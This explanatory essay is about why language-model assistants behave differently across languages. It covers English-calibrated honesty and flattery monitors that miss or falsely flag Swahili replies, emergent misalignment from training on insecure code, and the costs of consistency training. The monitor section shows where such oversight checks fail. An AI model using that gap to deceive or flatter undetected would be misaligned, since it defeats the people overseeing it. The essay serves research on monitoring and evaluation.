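A model's probabilities can differ between languages even for a plain fact. *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency* (2026) reports that Gemma 3 12B gives "Paris" a probability of 0.90 after "The capital of France is" but only 0.13 after the same words in German. The model probably knows the capital in both languages, and there may be more plausible ways to continue the German sentence. The paper therefore limits how far the answers in two languages may diverge, without requiring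 equal probabilities.

Such differences matter to a company that monitors a trait inside the model. Suppose it measures the residual stream's projection onto an English honesty direction and flags replies with low readings. With hypothetical numbers, honest English replies average 50 and deceptive ones 26, with a standard deviation of 8 in each group, so the company sets the threshold halfway, at 38. In Swahili, honest replies average 36 and deceptive ones 24, with a standard deviation of 6 in each group. The company would therefore flag most honest Swahili replies.

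A second monitor flags replies with flattery readings above 32. In English, ordinary replies average 20 and flattering ones 44, again with a standard deviation of 8. In Swahili, the averages are 8 and 20, with a standard deviation of 6, so the monitor misses most flattering replies. The table shows the resulting rates if the readings in each group follow a bell curve.

| Monitor | Threshold | False alarms | Real cases caught |
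|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty, English | 38 | 7% | 93% |
| Honesty, Swahili, English threshold | 38 | 63% | 99% |
| Honesty, Swahili, recalibrated | 27 | 7% | 69% |
| Flattery, English | 32 | 7% | 93% |
| Flattery, Swahili, English threshold | 32 | less than 0.01% | 2% |
| Flattery, Swahili, recalibrated | 17 | 7% | 69% |

To recalibrate, the company collects ordinary Swahili replies and sets

honesty threshold = Swahili average − 1.5 × Swahili standard deviation

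flattery threshold = Swahili average + 1.5 × Swahili standard deviation

This brings false alarms back to the English rate, but both monitors still miss about a third of real cases. The good and bad replies are three standard deviations apart in English and only two in Swahili, and changing the threshold cannot widen that gap. If the English direction captures only part of the trait, a direction computed from Swahili replies might separate good from bad better.

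Recalibration also assumes that the ordinary Swahili replies are acceptable. If the assistant really is less honest in Swahili, a lower threshold would hide the problem. Swahili speakers should therefore rate a sample of replies before the company treats them as normal.

Qwen3-32B's average default state met an English threshold for the assistant persona only in English. Yoo and colleagues suggest that each language may need its own threshold.

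### Same behavior and same neurons

An assistant can be consistent without using the same neurons in every language, since different neurons can add the same direction to the residual stream. Processing that looks more language-specific can even accompany better answers. Lim, Aji and Cohn (2025), in *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance*, gave multiple-choice questions to Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 models. At several layers, they estimated whether the stream favored the answers in the question's language or their English translations. The middle layers of the smallest models favored English, while the largest models leaned toward the question's language. The largest models were also more accurate, though their answers were only slightly more consistent between languages. This result doesn't contradict the evidence for shared concepts, because a stream that favors Swahili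 words could still represent their meaning as it does in English.

Shared neurons also don't guarantee the same behavior. They may be more active in one language than another, or later layers may use their output differently. *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* gives the example of a model that knows its user is British but answers a literature question with Shakespeare in English and Cervantes in Spanish. The researchers also estimated which answer Llama 3.1 8B favored at each of its 32 layers. Answers typical of a country associated with the prompt's language became much more common in the later layers, as the model's answer settled at around layers 22 to 25. Two languages could therefore share most of their processing and still produce different answers. However, the method is less reliable in early layers, so the difference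 may start sooner than it appears to.

### How different characters could come from different text

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that a model learns to simulate many characters as it learns to predict text, including real people, fictional ones and AI systems, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Each training example serves as evidence about what sort of character would give the reply it contains.

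This would explain emergent misalignment. Someone who secretly puts security flaws into code is more likely to be malicious in general, so training on such code makes the Assistant more like a malicious person. If the user's prompts in the training data ask for insecure code, the same replies suggest only that the Assistant follows instructions, and the model doesn't become broadly misaligned. Experiments on the model's internal features also support this explanation. When researchers strengthen features that respond to flattery or sarcasm by people in ordinary text, the Assistant becomes flattering or sarcastic too.

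Marks and colleagues don't discuss differences between languages, but Yoo and colleagues use their account as a possible explanation for the different assistant directions in Qwen3-32B. If text in each language portrays assistants differently, the model may learn a different range of characters to select from. In its simplest form, the selection works like an update of odds:

odds after training = odds from the text × strength of the evidence

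Suppose, with invented numbers, that honest advisers are 10 times as common as flatterers in English text but only twice as common in Swahili text. Suppose also that training in English multiplies the odds of an honest adviser by 20, and that this effect carries over fully to Swahili. The odds become 200 to 1 in English and 40 to 1 in Swahili, so the chance of a flatterer is 0.5% in English and 2.4% in Swahili. The assistant is mostly honest in both languages but flatters almost five times as often in Swahili. If the training didn't carry over at all, the chance in Swahili would stay at 33%. Marks and colleagues think the strict view of training as a change of odds is probably too strong, so the calculation only illustrates how differences between the English and Swahili text could still affect the assistant after training.

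A model could also have the same character in both languages but portray it badly in one. Marks and colleagues compare some of assistants' strange mistakes to those of an author who gets a fact wrong and so can't write a knowledgeable character. Similarly, a model with poor Swahili might produce a blunt or confused version of a courteous assistant. Better general training in Swahili would help then. If the model had instead learned a different character in Swahili, it would need Swahili text that portrays good assistants.

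In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared autoencoder features when a model answered as the Assistant, played a role or wrote a character in a story. The role-play personas kept a core of features associated with the Assistant, though they differed from the Assistant more and more in later layers. The story characters lacked this core. This suggests one way to test whether the Swahili assistant is a version of the English one, since a version should have the core too.

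Training could provide a more direct test. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which adding more descriptions of well-behaved AI systems to the early training text led to a better-behaved assistant. A researcher could add such descriptions only in Swahili and check whether the assistant also behaves better in English. If it does, the model probably draws on the same characters in both languages.

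It is also unclear how much of an assistant's behavior its character explains. Marks and colleagues discuss the possibility that later training adds something like a content filter on top of the character. If a model learned such a filter mostly from English examples, the filter might miss harmful requests in Swahili even if the Assistant's values were the same in both languages.

### Remedies and their costs

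Lim and colleagues tried to make answers more consistent by steering models toward English. They computed a mean-difference direction from 50 questions in English and in translation, and added it at the end of new questions. The 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model became more accurate and agreed more with its own English answers, while steering it the opposite way made its answers diverge. Steering helped larger models much less, and Qwen2.5 32B seemed to become more consistent but less accurate on two of the tests. Lim and colleagues also warn that English-centered methods may reinforce cultural biases outside reasoning tasks.

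Training seems more reliable than changing activations while the model runs. *A Systematic Evaluation of Cross-Lingual Consistency Enhancement Methods in Multilingual Language Models* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared methods of both kinds on three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. It measured consistency by how similarly a model ranks the possible answers in two languages. For three training methods, the table shows the change in Qwen2.5 7B's consistency, then the change in its accuracy, both in percentage points.

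| Training method | Simple facts | Academic questions | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefer the English answer | +21.0 / +18.1 | +1.2 / −0.3 | −1.4 / −13.4 |
| Prefer the answer most languages agree on | +2.3 / +2.1 | +2.4 / +1.2 | +0.6 / 0.0 |
| Match the rankings directly | +15.6 / +15.0 | +8.9 / +2.5 | +10.1 / +5.2 |

Matching the rankings raised consistency by 7.5 to 20.4 points across all models and tests. Following the majority also raised it in every case, but by at most 2.4 points. A method that changes activations at run time had little effect on two of the tests and reduced consistency on simple facts, by 15.7 points in the Aya model.

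The same method also showed why consistency is a poor goal by itself. When Qi and colleagues fitted it to simple facts and tested it on academic questions, Aya's consistency rose by 26.5 points, but its accuracy fell by 27.2, to about the level of guessing. The model had started choosing the same letter for almost every question. An assistant's persona could similarly become perfectly consistent by being equally bland in every language.

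Majority agreement can also favor wrong answers. The answers that Qi and colleagues selected this way were correct only 39% to 60% of the time. If an assistant flatters users in five of eight languages, training it toward the majority would spread flattery to the other three. A written description of how the assistant should behave is a better target for training its character.

The gains also carried over weakly to other tasks. Training on simple facts barely changed consistency on academic questions, and training on common-sense questions helped mainly when the model learned to match rankings and both sets of questions used lettered options. Making a model consistent about capital cities is therefore unlikely to make it equally honest or courteous in every language, which would require training on examples of those traits.

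Making a model's internal representations of two languages more similar isn't a dependable way to get training in one to carry over to the other. In *Why Better Cross-Lingual Alignment Fails for Better Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Veitsman, Liu and Schütze (2026) increased this similarity in XLM-R, a small model that analyzes text but doesn't write replies. They then trained it in English to classify sentences and tested it in nine other languages. When they trained the whole model, accuracy changed by −4 to +1 points from a starting level of 88%. When they trained only the final layer, the changes ranged from −20 to +15 points, and how similar the representations had become didn't reliably predict whether accuracy would rise or fall.

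One reason may be that, as Veitsman and colleagues found, the weight changes that bring languages closer were often almost at right angles to those that improve the task, so progress on one did little for the other. Alignment helped sentence classification most when it worked on whole sentences and later training left the aligned layers unchanged. XLM-R has no assistant persona, so the study is mainly a reason not to assume that closer representations will produce more similar behavior.

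Alignment can also remove differences that users want. A Korean user who asks for the emergency number shouldn't get 911. In *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Alignment*, Han, Agrawal and Briakou (2025) applied four alignment methods to a Gemma model with 12 billion parameters and tested it in six languages. General knowledge scores improved by 0.3 to 2.3 points on average, but every method lowered scores on questions about everyday life in different countries, by up to 3.4 points on average.

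Han and colleagues had removed the country names from these questions, so the model had to infer the country from the language. For Spanish, they counted answers for Spain as correct. Part of the loss may therefore come from the model guessing the user's country from the language less often. That makes the answers less useful to a Korean speaker in Seoul but may make them more useful to one in Los Angeles.

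Some of the lost answers could be recovered. Pushing the models toward English worked best at layer 20 of 48, while pushing them toward locally fitting answers worked best at layer 28. Applying each push at its best layer improved both kinds of score, but the strongly aligned models never fully regained what they had lost.

Later results suggest that how much a model loses when trained for consistency depends on the method. Qi and colleagues found no systematic loss on multiple-choice questions about culture. When the models answered freely, accuracy outside English sometimes fell, by 4.3 points in the worst case. *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies* trained models to prefer the answer most common across eight languages. Llama 3.1 8B's consistency rose from 0.41 to 0.48, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement. But its answers matched the user's stated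 country 43.1% of the time, down from 49.9%, and it lost between 5 and 8 points on cultural knowledge. Gemma 2 27B made a similar gain but lost about 2 points on each measure. A less strict version of the training recovered most of Llama's losses.

### What should stay fixed and what should adapt

The case for a fixed persona is strongest where a change of language would leave some users worse off. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of two models that gave more stigmatizing answers about mental illness in Chinese than in English and underestimated the severity of depression. No local custom justifies that, and political opinions are another example. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, a Llama model voted yes on 94% of Swiss proposals in Italian but on 54% to 65% of the same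 proposals in the other three languages. A fixed character also makes testing easier, because a result in one language is better evidence of how the model behaves in the others.

However, an assistant that behaves identically everywhere will probably behave as English speakers expect. *Cross-Lingual Response Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026), which compares Claude's replies in six languages, points out that a reply can be factually correct but wrong for the situation. Even speakers of French or Romanian may get replies that follow English conventions. The content may need to change too. Bui and colleagues describe a health chatbot for women in India that lost marks on a standard test because its dietary advice didn't match a list of fish sold in the United States.

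Experts disagree about how consistent a model should be across languages. Bui and colleagues asked 348 professionals in Germany, Spain and the United States whether medical answers should be the same in every language or reflect the culture associated with the language. Only 19% of anthropologists chose consistency, compared with 54% of medical professionals and 61% of language-technology researchers. Among medical professionals, 57% in the United States preferred cultural adaptation, compared with 35% in Germany. The question didn't separate content from style, so some who chose consistency might still welcome a different tone in each language.

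Language is also a poor guide to culture. As Bui and colleagues note, a question in Spanish could come from a doctor in Madrid, a health worker in rural Mexico or a patient in Buenos Aires. An assistant that adapts its content should therefore rely on the user's country if the user has stated it. *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies* says that adapting to the language is still often appropriate when the model doesn't know who the user is.

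This suggests, as a rough rule, that the assistant that helps with letters to landlords should have the same name, be equally honest and agree to the same requests in every language. Its forms of address, directness and humor should suit the language, and the facts it gives, such as tenants' rights, should depend on where the user lives.

Honesty and directness are hard to separate in practice. If a customer wants to put a small lie in a letter, the assistant might say "I'd leave that out, because it isn't true" in English and make the same point more gently in Japanese. Native speakers could check whether readers of both replies understand that the assistant advises against the lie. If readers of the Japanese reply think the assistant has no objection, the replies differ in substance as well as style.
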